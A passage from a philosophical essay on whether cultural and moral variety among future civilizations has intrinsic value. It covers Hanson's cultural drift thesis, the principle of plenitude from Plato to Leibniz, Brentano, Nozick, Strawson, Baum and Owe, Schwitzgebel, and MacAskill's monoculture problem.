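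Researchers can test Hanson's claim that cultural variety has been lost, and recent evidence is against a simple version of it. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Of 40 values, 27 had diverged across countries. When first surveyed, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in a child; in the latest surveys, 18 and 49 percent did. Divorce and abortion were also among the subjects on which countries diverged most, and both are deep matters by Hanson's own standard. Countries in the same region did become more alike. Hanson could answer that the surveys cover whole populations, not elites, and that a few regional blocs provide far less variety than hundreds of thousands of villages did. But "monoculture" is a poor description of a world whose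 countries disagree more about family life than they did forty years ago.

The forecast of decline is also shaky. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer notes that Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson relies on, said his results were not a forecast. Leading cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think that universities and research institutions have made progress depend less on population size. Hanson accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts that it will arrive in time, which is hard to defend now that AI systems do research.

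*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a deeper objection about what counts as success. It asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection has worked as it should if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that a very different successor would discard, as Christians discarded much of pagan Rome, and that the fall of a global culture would probably be widely destructive. In the interview he lists democracy, gender equality and open inquiry among the things at risk. But then he is judging cultures by what they contain, and survival matters because it protects those things.

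In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Will MacAskill argues that a society's higher fertility or faster growth does not show that it is morally better. Hanson's best answer is that a lineage that dies out can't achieve any of its aims. Survival is therefore necessary for lasting success, but it is not a measure of it, because a slave society might outbreed and conquer its neighbors. Values can also spread without births, as opposition to slavery did when people changed their minds.

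Hanson wants more variety and more selection, but a great deal of selection might eliminate the variety. Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that competition leads people and institutions to chase simple indicators of success, and that this gradually removes the variation that later adaptation depends on.

Diversity also works as insurance in Hanson's own forecast, where humanity survives the failure of its main culture because a few groups kept apart from it. But humanity loses the ideals that those groups do not share, so a world insured against collapse may still be poorly protected against moral loss.

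### How much insurance, and for how long?

On the square-root assumption, two independent civilizations have an expected value of about 0.14, five have 0.20, ten have 0.25 and a hundred have 0.31. The expected value never exceeds 0.32, however many there are. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first ten or so, and independence soon matters more than numbers. Ten fully independent civilizations do better than a hundred with a 50% chance of all sharing the same fate, which have an expected value of about 0.21. Bargaining or war among the civilizations could change all of these figures.

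A minority also needs more resources to insure against moral error than against decline. A group as small as the Amish may be enough to restart a civilization, but diversity does little to protect against moral error if the only people with sound values control a thousandth of the resources.

Hedging against moral error makes sense only while there is serious doubt about which values are right. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on that question before doing anything irreversible, and in the passage Hanson quotes, he favors more cultural and political diversity in the meantime. If the doubt ever ended, leaving nine tenths of the resources to civilizations known to be wrong would give up about two thirds of the achievable value. The need for protection against collapse would remain, because new diseases and technologies will keep arising. But that protection depends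 on societies having different weaknesses, which they could have even if they agreed about what is good.

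## Why have philosophers thought that variety itself makes a world better?

Discovery and insurance are reasons to value variety for its effects. A much older view is that a world is better for containing many kinds of thing, even if nobody learns from the variety or is made safer by it. This view began in theology, as an answer to why a perfect God would make worms and stones as well as angels. Later philosophers tried to defend a similar conclusion without appealing to God.

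### A world with nothing left out

In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy (1936) traces what he calls the *principle of plenitude* through two thousand years of European thought. In its simplest form, the principle holds that a good or complete world contains every possible kind of being. Lovejoy also uses the name for related claims, including that a world is better the more things it contains.

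He finds the earliest version in Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue about the making of the universe. The maker is good, and a good being envies nothing, so he wants everything to be as much like himself as possible. He works from a model that includes the forms of all living things. After making the immortal beings, he has the lesser gods make the mortal ones, because the universe would be incomplete without them.

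This argument infers what the world contains from the character of its creator, and it works only if it is already good for each kind of creature to exist. Otherwise a creator who left out wasps would be withholding nothing of value. Lovejoy points out that Plato assumes this without saying so. The *Timaeus* therefore explains why a good creator would produce variety if variety is good, but gives little reason to think that it is. Plato also held that the highest good needs nothing outside itself. If so, it is hard to see how any world, however varied, could add to it.

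In the third century, Plotinus turned the maker's generosity into a law of nature. He argued that perfect things give something of themselves, as fire gives off heat and snow gives off cold. The highest reality, which he called the One, overflows into a lower level of being, which produces a lower one still, until every possible grade exists. Plotinus used this to explain why the world contains bad things. He assumed that things that differ in kind also differ in rank, so a world of many kinds must include some that are worse than others. He compared anyone who complains about this to a theatergoer who objects that a tragedy has peasants as well as heroes. He also held that it is better for an animal to be eaten by another than never to have existed.

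### Aquinas's angel and stone

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave more detailed arguments. In one, as Lovejoy reports it, a perfect agent makes its effects resemble it as closely as they can. What is single and simple in God can appear in creatures only in pieces, so many kinds of creature together can resemble God better than any one kind could. Theopolis Institute's *Thomas Affirms Difference* (2013) quotes another argument from his *Summa contra Gentiles*. God is good and also gives goodness to others, so a creature that can benefit others is more like God than one that is merely good itself. Aquinas thinks one creature can benefit another only if the two are unequal, so he concludes that the best creation contains creatures of different grades.

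Modern writers on diversity more often mention Aquinas's remark about an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe, who take it from Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983), quote him as saying that an angel may be better than a stone without two angels being better than an angel and a stone. They treat this as an early statement of the intuition that two kinds of thing are better than one, all else equal. The remark comes from his commentary on the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of the Middle Ages. The fuller passage, which Theopolis Institute gives, makes a stronger claim, because Aquinas grants that all else is not equal and the angel is better than the stone. He still concludes that a universe of angels and other things is better than a universe of angels alone, because a universe is perfect in proportion to the diversity of natures in it, not the number of individuals.

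For civilizations, this would mean that replacing one of two excellent societies with a much worse one of a different kind could improve the world. Anyone who gives diversity little weight, as Baum and Owe do, would reject that conclusion.

Aquinas's reasons also depend on God. If variety is good because it represents God, its value comes from its relation to something else, just as Napoleon's hat is valuable because it was his. Variety could still be good for its own sake, and Lovejoy reads Aquinas as treating the orderly variety of things as an end in itself. But an atheist who accepted the rest of the argument would have no reason to accept its conclusion.

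Another difficulty is that if every possible kind of thing makes the world better, bad kinds do too. Aquinas accepted that a universe without evil would be less good than ours, since lions could not live as lions if they never killed asses. This was easier for him and Plotinus to say because they thought evil was a lack of good, so even the lowest creature was a small good. That is hard to believe about a civilization devoted to torture, which contains agony and not just an absence of pleasure. Aquinas and Plotinus were also trying to justify a world that already existed, whereas anyone who used the principle to choose a future would have to add cruelty wherever it was missing.

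### Leibniz on richness and order

Around 1700, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that not everything possible can exist, because some possible things rule out others. He held that every possible thing has some claim to exist, and that the actual world is the one that meets the most of these claims at once. He thought simple laws of nature let more things exist together. Governing a world by complicated laws, he wrote, would be like building with round stones, which leave gaps that other materials would fill.

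In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz describes the most perfect world as the one that is simplest in its hypotheses and richest in phenomena. Lovejoy thinks Leibniz values simple laws because they let the world contain more things, though Lovejoy finds this connection hard to follow. Leibniz may instead value order as a second good alongside richness. On Lovejoy's reading, an unconnected collection of kinds would be as good as an orderly system with as many kinds. If order has value of its own, how the kinds fit together matters too.

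Leibniz also wavered about whether better kinds count for more. Lovejoy illustrates the problem with crocodiles. If a human being has far more perfection than a crocodile, God should have used the crocodiles' space and matter to make more humans. Leibniz needed to defend the existence of crocodiles, so in practice he counted kinds and ignored their rank.

Leibniz's most persuasive examples come from the *Theodicy* (1710), where he remarks that nobody sensible would fill a library with a thousand fine copies of Virgil or eat nothing but partridge. The choice between a hundred different civilizations and a hundred copies of one is similar. But a second copy of Virgil is useless because the owner has already read the first, and partridge every night is dull for the person eating it. The people in a copied civilization are living their lives for the first time, so the repetition would disappoint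 only someone observing all the copies, and there may be no such observer.

### From kinds of creature to kinds of society

In this tradition, humanity was a single link in the chain of beings, so a hundred human civilizations with different ideals would not obviously make the world fuller. Lovejoy describes how German writers of the late eighteenth century extended the principle of plenitude to cultures and beliefs. Most Enlightenment thinkers had assumed that reason is the same in everyone, so any sensible person anywhere should be able to recognize a true religion or a great work of art. The Romantics came to believe that diversity is part of what makes human life excellent. Many of them argued that if God values variety so highly, people who want to imitate God should value it too.

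The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher applied this idea to religion. He told the deists to stop seeking one rational creed for all humanity because, he thought, religion as a whole exists only in all its forms together. He also thought that nations should have distinctive characters, much as Johann Gottfried Herder had held that each nation has its own kind of happiness. But Schleiermacher's argument about religion seems to depend on each religion expressing a real relation between human beings and the universe. If so, a religion that expressed nothing real would add nothing, and the variety would be good because each religion holds part of the truth.

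The young Friedrich Schiller went further. He wrote in his *Philosophical Letters* that everything the mind can produce has a right to a place in creation, and that even error makes the universe more complete. Unlike most versions of plenitude, this one clearly applies to value systems that are wrong. But Schiller's only reason is that creation should be full, and someone who doubts the value of variety has no reason to accept that.

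Lovejoy thought that valuing difference had greatly enriched the arts and helped people understand foreign cultures. But he warned that a person who says yes to everything has no character. Human beings have to choose, unlike the God of plenitude, who could give existence to every possibility. He also warned that valuing difference could lead to nationalism. Peoples who began by cherishing their own culture as one contribution to humanity's variety came to think it superior, and then to feel a mission to impose it on everyone else. In *The Meaning of Romanticism for the Historian of Ideas* (1941), he wrote that some political consequences of German ideas from the 1790s had appeared only in his own time, and he counted the Romantic love of national peculiarity among the influences that had helped fascism.

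Lovejoy did not think this history refuted the idea. In *The Great Chain of Being*, he calls the discovery that diversity has intrinsic worth one of the great discoveries of the human mind. Conquest contradicts the principle, since an empire that makes everyone alike destroys the diversity that was supposed to be valuable. But the history is a reason for caution about how people will use the principle, because it is easier to love one's own distinctiveness than distinctiveness in general.

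### Wholes worth more than their parts

Moore's principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, offers a way to defend variety without appealing to a creator. His main example is a person's appreciation of something beautiful. The beautiful object is worth little if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness is worth little on its own, but together they make one of the greatest goods there are. In the same way, a hundred different civilizations might be worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

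The principle allows this result but does not support it, because it is equally consistent with the view that similar civilizations make a better whole, as identical columns may suit a temple. A defender of variety needs a further principle about which wholes gain value.

Franz Brentano, a philosopher who taught in Vienna in the late nineteenth century, believed in a principle he called the good of variety. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm reconstructed it in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986). Suppose three things are equally good, and the first two are alike while the third is different. Then, other things equal, a whole made of the first and third is better than a whole made of the first and second. For example, enjoying a painting and a piece of music would be better than enjoying two very similar paintings, even if each experience is equally good on its own.

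This principle is more modest than Aquinas's claim. It compares only wholes whose parts have the same value, so it never requires swapping an angel for a stone. It also applies only to combinations of good things, so it gives no reason to add a civilization devoted to torture. But Brentano and Chisholm think people can see that the principle is correct by reflecting on it, and the examples that make it look correct mostly come from one person's experience. Someone who has just seen one painting may get less from another like it. We can stipulate that each experience is equally good, but it is hard to be sure that our reaction to the example reflects that assumption. No one lives in all hundred civilizations, so extending the principle to them requires further argument.

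Whether the principle applies also depends on what the parts are. If they are whole societies, those with different value systems could be equally good, even if some hold false beliefs about what matters. If they are the value systems themselves, anyone who thinks one system is correct will deny that they are equally good, and so will deny that the principle applies.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick tried to explain why variety would matter. He proposed that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its degree of organic unity, meaning how far it unifies diverse material. The more diverse the material and the more tightly unified, the greater the value. A good painting brings many shapes and colors into one composition, and a good scientific theory explains a wide range of facts with a few laws. Nozick's account makes sense of Leibniz's pairing of richness with simplicity,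 if we take order to be good in itself.

Nozick requires unity as well as diversity. Suppose, for illustration, that we score each from 0 to 10 and multiply the scores. A hundred very different civilizations that have never heard of one another might score 9 for diversity and 1 for unity, which gives 9. If they trade, argue and share a history, they might score 7 for each, which gives 49. The copied future also does badly, because it has little diversity and resemblance alone does not give it unity.

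Katie McShane raises a similar point about nature. She imagines a world whose contents are so numerous and varied that it has hardly any cohesion. Baum and Owe reply that the obvious objection to such a world is instrumental, because its ecosystem would work badly. On Nozick's view, the lack of unity would be a loss even if everything worked. Civilizations scattered among distant stars might each be highly valuable, yet their differences might add almost no further value. For those differences to add more, the civilizations would need to stay in contact, and as Lévi-Strauss observed, long contact tends to make societies alike. A single federation containing many ways of life might do better than independent powers.

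Nozick's measure can also give a high value to something bad. A well-run tyranny can coordinate soldiers, engineers, spies and poets more tightly than a free society does, but that doesn't make it better. The measure therefore has to exclude unities organized around doing harm, which requires a judgment of good and bad that organic unity alone doesn't provide.

### When another of the same kind counts for less

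A different approach holds that each additional thing of the same kind adds less value than the one before, without treating variety itself as an ingredient of value. Hurka defends principles of this sort about population. He observes that many of us think an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many, apart from its effects on those already alive. Philosophers call such views variable value theories. According to *Population Ethics*, a survey of the field, these theories rank small populations mostly by total well-being and large ones mostly by average well-being.

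Applying the same rule separately to each kind of thing favors variety. Suppose the first angel in a universe adds 10 units of value, the first stone adds 1, and each further member of a kind adds half as much as the last. Two angels are then worth 15 and an angel and a stone are worth 11, so Aquinas is wrong about that comparison. But a fifth angel would add only about 0.6, so a universe with four angels would gain more from its first stone than from another angel.

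Suppose the first civilization of each kind adds 1 unit of value, and each further copy adds half as much as the one before. A hundred different civilizations are then worth 100, while a hundred identical ones are worth just under 2. The difference would be smaller if the added value fell more slowly with each copy.

However, this argument works only if we count by kinds of civilization, and Hurka's principles are about numbers of people. The varied future and the copied future have equally many people who are equally well off, so a rule based only on population size and well-being ranks them the same. Anyone who ranks the varied future higher has to explain why value should diminish within each value system, and not within each language, species or style of cooking. Forethought's Saturation View, for instance, applies diminishing value to similar experiences. They also have to explain what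 counts as a separate kind, because otherwise a hundred sects that differ only over the date of a festival could each count as one, and their value would not diminish.

The approach needs neither a creator nor a spectator, but it has an uncomfortable consequence for individuals. A woman in the hundredth copy of a civilization has a life as good for her as her counterpart's is in the first, yet her civilization adds almost nothing to the value of the world. Defenders can reply that this is a claim about how much her civilization improves the world, not about how anyone should treat her. But the two are hard to separate in an emergency. If rescuers could save either a duplicate civilization or a unique one of the same size, then under the principle they should save the unique one. That may be acceptable as a tiebreaker, but if the value of additional copies declines steeply enough, they should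 also save a unique civilization of a thousand people over a duplicate with a billion.

Bad things raise a further problem. If each additional civilization devoted to torture also counted for less than the one before, the hundredth would hardly be bad at all. Defenders could apply the rule only to good things, but they would need to explain why bad things should be treated differently.

### Is the value of variety merely aesthetic?

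Defenders of variety often compare the world to a work of art. Plotinus wrote about painters and tragedies, and the twelfth-century philosopher Peter Abelard argued that a picture may be more beautiful with some ugly colors in it than in a single color. Yee, whom Baum and Owe quote for the clearest statement that social diversity has intrinsic value, calls such diversity beautiful and glorious. The comparison invites the objection that the preference for a varied world is only a matter of taste. We picture all hundred civilizations side by side and find the varied set more interesting. The people who live in them have no such view, and those who are serfs remain serfs, unlike actors who play peasants in a tragedy and then go home.

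The first part of the objection is that aesthetic value requires a spectator. Baum and Owe make this point about the suggestion that biodiversity is intrinsically valuable because it inspires awe, since awe requires someone to feel it. The second part is that even if aesthetic value is real, it is too slight to weigh against how well people's lives go.

Moore replied to the first part of the objection by asking his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. But later in *Principia Ethica* he wrote that beauty nobody is aware of has negligible value compared with the awareness of beauty, which largely concedes the second part of the objection.

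Livermore compares variety with equality, which suggests that a preference for a pattern need not be aesthetic, since people who want well-being spread equally are not admiring its symmetry. But inequality gives the worse off grounds for complaint, which is much of why it seems to matter morally. Nobody in the copied future is worse off because other civilizations are the same, so the comparison gives only limited support for valuing variety.

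A more promising reply is that the inhabitants of the civilizations can be the spectators that variety needs. Moore held that when people appreciate something fine, it is part of a valuable whole and not just a cause of pleasant feelings, and that this whole is better when the thing really exists. Citizens of a copied civilization might enjoy novels about ninety-nine imaginary societies just as much as they would enjoy learning about real ones. The varied future would still contain something better, because its citizens would admire ways of life that people actually lead.

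This gives variety a value that does not reduce to happiness, discovery or safety. It also excludes bad kinds of variety, since Moore counted the admiration of evil among the worst things there are. But variety has this value only where people know about and appreciate one another's ways of life, so civilizations that never learned of one another, or felt only contempt for one another, would have almost none of it.

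## Does the value of variety extend to moral disagreement?

Moral views, unlike beautiful paintings, can contradict each other. If one civilization believes killing animals for food is wrong and another believes it is harmless, at least one of them seems to be mistaken, and it isn't obvious why a world would be better for containing the mistake. Baum and Owe call this a quandary. Moral views are often about what has intrinsic value, so anyone who finds intrinsic value in moral diversity also values disagreement about what has intrinsic value.

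### The last objects in the universe

Baum and Owe test their intuitions on imaginary cases, starting with objects, which have no morals. Suppose the universe is about to end and humanity can save only the contents of one space capsule, which will last forever with nobody to see it. The only things available are cups, balls and shoes. Baum and Owe would send one of each rather than three cups, and they think a second cup would add less value than the first. They admit that this preference may depend on the objects' connection with humanity, since the objects would be the last traces of us, just as the value of Napoleon's hat depends on Napoleon.

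To remove that connection, they imagine blarghs, criftulas and dombits. We know only that these objects differ and can exist only inside the capsule. They would still choose one of each, and would still hope for that result if a random process filled the capsule. They confidently conclude that diversity sometimes has intrinsic value. But the preference for one of each may only be hedging, since any of these unknown objects might be worthless. Cups, balls and shoes don't raise that problem, so a preference for variety in both versions is better evidence of intrinsic value than a preference in either one alone.

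Next they put three people in the capsule and assume that each will live equally well whoever the others are. They would prefer a racially diverse group, even if all three were violent bank robbers, and they would also prefer people with different moral views. But most of what makes a mistaken moral view bad is the harm its holders do, and their assumption removes that harm. The capsule example therefore supports moral diversity only where the diversity makes no one's life worse.

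Baum and Owe are unsure about one version, in which the capsule must hold three people in excruciating pain, who could all suffer the same kind of pain or three different kinds. They tentatively prefer one kind, because the existence of each further kind of pain may itself be bad, but they don't trust their intuitions about the diversity of bad things. Their doubt matters for moral disagreement because a cruel moral view may be more like a pain than like a cup.

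### How much variety, and at what price?

Even if some variety is good, more might not be better. Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible and changes nothing else about them. If all of humanity went in, everyone might come out speaking a common language and another that nobody else speaks. They see the appeal of moderate diversity, since a painting can have too much going on in it, but they lean toward maximizing diversity. They suspect that the wish for moderation comes from the problems great diversity causes in practice, from aesthetic taste, or from the difficulty of picturing anything so complex. They call the question difficult and their intuitions indecisive.

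They also want variety in the overall pattern. Given a hundred objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types rather than a hundred, so that some types would be more common than others.

The box is hard to apply to moral views. A person can gain a private language and go on living as before, but someone who gains a new morality will treat other people differently. If everyone had a morality that nobody else shared, they could hardly rely on one another, so the box could not change only their values.

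In Baum and Owe's last case, which they adapt from debates about what a very powerful AI might do, a genie offers to rearrange the entire universe in whatever way is morally best. If well-being is what matters, the best plan may be to find the arrangement of matter that produces the most of it and repeat that arrangement everywhere, which would leave very little diversity. Baum and Owe disagree about what to ask for. One would use diversity only as a tiebreaker between universes that are equally good in other ways, while the other would give it a little weight.

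Suppose the tiled universe scores 1,000 on all values other than diversity, while a varied universe scores 990 on those values and earns another 20 for its diversity. The author who gives diversity some weight would choose the varied universe, and the author who uses it only as a tiebreaker would choose the tiled one. If the varied universe scored only 900 on the other values, both would choose the tiled one. They list the low importance of diversity among their less certain findings, but if they are right, a bad value system would rarely be worth preserving just because it is different.

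### A planet nobody will ever visit

Schwitzgebel is more enthusiastic about moral diversity. He starts from Bailey and Nguyen's draft paper, whose case for it is mostly instrumental. In *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"*, Nguyen and Bailey (2025) focus on people who disagree about the goal, such as two teachers who differ over whether a student who plagiarized needs punishment or a second chance. They set aside the ordinary division of labor, in which people agree on a goal and share the work.

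They suggest that some good temperaments exclude others. A person who is quick to anger at injustice will tend to overlook reasons for sympathy, while a very forgiving person will tend to overlook reasons for anger. If a community needs both, the virtues may be balanced only in the community as a whole. They also apply the discovery argument to morality, borrowing from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's work on how scientists should divide their efforts among rival theories.

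Nguyen and Bailey say that none of this is conclusive. One of their arguments is that it is good in itself to make room for autistic people, angry people and others who don't fit an average norm. They worry that this may be the wrong kind of reason, because being welcoming to people with a certain outlook does not show that the outlook is a good one to have.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects us to prefer a planet with life to bare rock, one with reefs and forests to one with only microbes, and one with creatures that make art and jokes to one without them. Then he asks whether we would want those creatures to share all their values or to disagree. He hopes they disagree, and not because disagreement would make them happier or please an imaginary spectator.

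He gives two reasons for not treating ethics as an exception. The first is that ethical questions are often indeterminate or tragic, with no single best answer that everyone should come to accept. The second is that ethical values blur into other values. A philosophy professor, a civil rights lawyer, an athlete and a farmer care about different things, and he sees no point in sorting their concerns into those that may vary and those that should be the same for everyone.

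Neither reason fully supports his conclusion. If a dilemma has several equally good answers, people who give different answers need not be wrong, but it doesn't follow that their disagreement makes the world better. The farmer and the athlete could agree completely about what is worth doing and pursue different parts of it. The last step of the thought experiment also varies too much at once, because the inhabitants who disagree about ethics also have different skills, passions and projects. A fairer test would compare two planets with equally varied arts, sports, professions and personalities, where only one planet's inhabitants agree about how to treat each other. Someone who wanted the reefs and the jokes might not regret that agreement.

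### Can anyone want other people to be wrong?

One reader replied to Schwitzgebel's post with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Would it be better if some people pulled the lever and others refused? If one choice is right, anyone who hopes for a mixture is hoping that some people will act wrongly.

Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2003), in *Differentiating diversities*, give a general version of this worry. Someone who regards gender equality as a moral good thinks everyone in every culture should value it. They argue that a person who values tolerance but would prefer a world in which many people don't is either incoherent or treating tolerance as a matter of taste.

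The argument applies to some moral differences but not all. Two people can agree that justice and mercy are both good while disagreeing about which comes first. Someone can want both kinds of people to exist without denying that justice and mercy are moral goods. The argument therefore applies to the teachers who disagree about the plagiarist, but not to people who reject tolerance altogether.

Even there, the wish need not be contradictory. A person can think that the rejection of tolerance makes the world worse in one way and more varied in another, just as a lie can be dishonest and kind. Their overall preference depends on how much variety counts. If it counts as little as Baum and Owe think, that person will nearly always want the intolerant to change their minds.

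### Ideals and the rules that let them coexist

In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argues that we can wholeheartedly want moral variety. He observes that people form pictures of an ideal life, devoted perhaps to duty, personal honor, contemplation, power or closeness to nature. The same person can feel the attraction of several of these, sometimes within hours, but no single life could realize them all. We can consistently want other people to live the lives that we can't. We can hold firmly to one ideal and still strongly wish for incompatible ideals to have firm followers. If those followers come into conflict with us, we can take our own side without regretting that the other side exists.

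Strawson's example is a failed attempt at friendship between the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist D. H. Lawrence. Russell decided there was nothing in what Lawrence said, and Lawrence told him to go back to mathematics. Strawson thinks that someone who knows both outlooks can say that each man is right and want both outlooks to exist, in conflict.

Strawson treats rules differently from ideals. People can't pursue any ideal without some kind of society, and no society lasts unless its members mostly keep its rules. He adds that those rules are morally binding only if they also protect the interests of the people subject to them. He expects almost any moral system to include some duty to help others, a duty not to injure them, some form of honesty, and a principle of justice under which those who make claims on others accept claims in return.

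The distinction between ideals and rules resolves much of the worry about coherence. A contemplative can be glad that other people are adventurers, because contemplation is an ideal. But a ban on injuring people is a rule, and wanting variety in it would mean wanting some people to go unprotected. Tolerance belongs mostly with the rules, which is why it sounds odd to hope that many people will reject it.

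Strawson also values this variety for its own sake, or very nearly. Mill defended diversity as a way of finding the truth, but Strawson's liberal doesn't believe there is one truth about how to live, and "will simply welcome the ethical diversity" of a free society. Someone who thinks contemplation is the only good life for everybody won't find that persuasive.

The line between ideals and rules is also less clear than it seems. An ideal of military honor needs a military code, and disputes about abortion or the treatment of animals are disputes about whom the rules protect. People can still cooperate without agreeing on everything. In *The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, Amélie Rorty (1992) argues that they can share general principles while interpreting and justifying them differently, and that some principles are better left ambiguous. But she warns that unchecked diversity can end in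 chaos. *Moral Diversity Fosters Cultural Looseness and Reduces Norm Policing* (2026) argues that more morally diverse communities may tolerate more deviance and enforce their norms less.

Strawson's argument supports diversity within civilizations much better than diversity between them. He favors a society with many ideals, none of which takes over the common morality. He calls people who value such diversity the natural, though perhaps sympathetic, enemies of anyone who tries to turn a single ideal into everyone's rules. A hundred civilizations, each organized around one ideal, could be a hundred societies of the kind he opposes. An outside observer might enjoy the contrast between them, but a would-be monk born in the civilization of warriors would have nowhere to pursue that life.

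### Do people want moral diversity around them?

Haidt and colleagues also asked students at the University of Virginia how much diversity they wanted. In two studies, 32 members of a fraternity and 39 psychology students from outside the fraternities and sororities gave ratings from 0, meaning that everyone should be like them, to 9, meaning that most people should be unlike them and spread over every category. On average, both groups wanted more diversity of class, ethnicity and religion than of moral and political opinion. These are some of the psychology students' average ratings:

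| Diversity of | At the university | In a small seminar | In a roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 6.79 | 7.05 | 4.41 |
| Religion | 6.59 | 7.08 | 4.87 |
| Views on abortion | 5.33 | 5.44 | 3.69 |
| Views on gun control | 4.51 | 5.51 | 3.64 |

In a third study, 248 students read facts about a stranger and rated how each would affect their wish to work with or date that person. Differences of race, religion and class hardly mattered in a study partner, but students were less willing to work with someone who disagreed with them about abortion, gay rights or politics. For a date, differences of race and religion put them off as well.

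These students were lukewarm about moral diversity but didn't reject it, and their ratings for a seminar were above the scale's midpoint of 4.5. They also wanted about as much religious diversity as ethnic diversity. The researchers counted religion as a demographic trait, although a religion usually includes a value system. The students may have been thinking of religion as family background. When the fraternity members judged 43 imaginary applicants, they were least welcoming to a born-again Christian who tries to convert people.

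The results are weak evidence about whether moral diversity is good, as Haidt and colleagues acknowledge. The study asked students at one university, more than twenty years ago, hypothetical questions about people they might live with, study with or date. Someone can dread sharing a room with an opponent of abortion and still be glad that such people exist. But the ratings give a reason to be wary of the distant planet example, because it is easy to welcome moral conflict when only creatures we will never meet would have to live with it.

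### Where should the limit fall?

Schwitzgebel follows Bailey and Nguyen in excluding Nazis, and he hopes that disagreements on his planet will stop short of genocide. But if diversity is good in itself, why wouldn't a Nazi civilization add at least a little value? One possible answer is that it would, but that the suffering of its victims matters vastly more. Another is that variety has value only among things acceptable to begin with, so a cruel value system adds nothing.

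The answers differ when nobody acts on the cruel belief. A few hermits might approve of slavery but never meet anyone they could enslave. If a cruel belief adds valuable variety that is merely outweighed by the harm it causes, the world is slightly better for having the hermits' opinion in it. That is hard to accept, and Baum and Owe's doubts about the value of varied pains also count against it. It seems more plausible that the opinion adds no value.

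But then somebody has to decide which value systems are acceptable. Strawson's minimum is a reasonable start but too low for this purpose. He allows that even a slave society comes closer to having a real morality once masters recognize duties to their slaves. His rules also mainly concern what members of a community owe one another, so a civilization could follow them at home while tormenting foreigners or animals. A better minimum would protect everyone a civilization affects, including the children born into it.

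Any such minimum will be controversial. Someone who thinks that killing animals for food is a grave wrong would have to exclude nearly every large society that has ever existed, which would leave little variety to value. Schwitzgebel would permit moral diversity at least within "the bounds of reasonable disagreement", but people with different ethical views also differ about where those bounds lie.

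## Can a theory of the best future count variety?

The examples of capsules and distant planets may persuade someone that variety matters, but they don't show how much happiness it is worth. A *population axiology*, a theory that ranks possible populations from better to worse, might answer that question, but most existing ones leave variety out. In April 2026, Forethought published a draft in which MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney propose one that includes it.

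### The monoculture problem

MacAskill argues that, on almost every existing theory of value, a future society with a fixed stock of resources for creating lives should find the life that yields the most well-being per unit of resources, then make as many copies of it as possible. He calls this the monoculture problem. It has so far been only theoretical, because nobody can copy a person, and institutions that tried to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off. Digital minds, if they are possible, would change this, because a society could search for the most efficient design and copy it perfectly.

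MacAskill compares two worlds of the same enormous size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, the best lives are only modestly better than the worst, and hardly any two people are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two principles that most axiologies accept imply the opposite:

- **Pareto:** If two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first and someone is better off, the first world is better.
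- **Anonymity:** If two worlds have the same number of people at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

We can see why in a world of three people, where a painter has a well-being of 8, a farmer has 9 and a physicist has 10.

1. Raise the painter and the farmer to 10, and leave their lives otherwise as they were. By Pareto, this world is better than the original.
2. Compare it with a world of three identical physicists, each at 10. Both worlds have three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
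3. The three identical physicists are therefore better than the original painter, farmer and physicist.

Total well-being gives the same ranking (30 against 27), as does average well-being (10 against 9), and egalitarians have a further reason to prefer the physicists, who are all equally well off. To avoid the conclusion, MacAskill restricts both principles to worlds that contain the same kinds of life. The first step still holds because the painter still paints, but the second fails because three physicists are not the same mix of lives as a painter, a farmer and a physicist.

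One reader of MacAskill's replies to comments suggests that the problem may be less serious than it looks. If friendship is part of well-being, and a clone of yourself makes a poor friend, then a world of copies would be worse for the people in it, and the smallest thing worth copying would be a whole community. The reader doubts that many copies of an improved Earth would be obviously worse than a more plural world. This comparison is close to the choice between a hundred different civilizations and a hundred copies of one, so a strong dislike of Homogeneity may not apply to that choice.

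### Four arguments for variety

MacAskill first asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than any that anyone has yet felt. It never happens, because society spends all its resources on repeating another moment that would be very slightly better. He feels that this would be a tremendous loss, and notes that the tradition of plenitude expresses a similar feeling.

His second argument starts with someone who could live for an extraordinarily long time, and who might either relive the best possible experience forever or have a wide range of wonderful ones. MacAskill thinks most of us would choose the range, even if we could be sure of never getting bored. He then borrows a test from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, who proposed judging an outcome impartially by imagining that you will live every life in it. If you would want those lives to vary, that is some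 reason to think variety makes the outcome better. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's post, doubts that anyone can imagine endless repetition without boredom. The preference for a varied life may just be a fear of boredom that people can't set aside, even when told to assume they won't be bored.

The third argument is that many goods seem to have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Perhaps lives and experiences also add less value when they repeat what already exists. But we admire the original *David* partly because Michelangelo invented it. If two sculptors independently carved identical statues, we might admire both equally. The example may therefore show that originality matters, which is different from variety.

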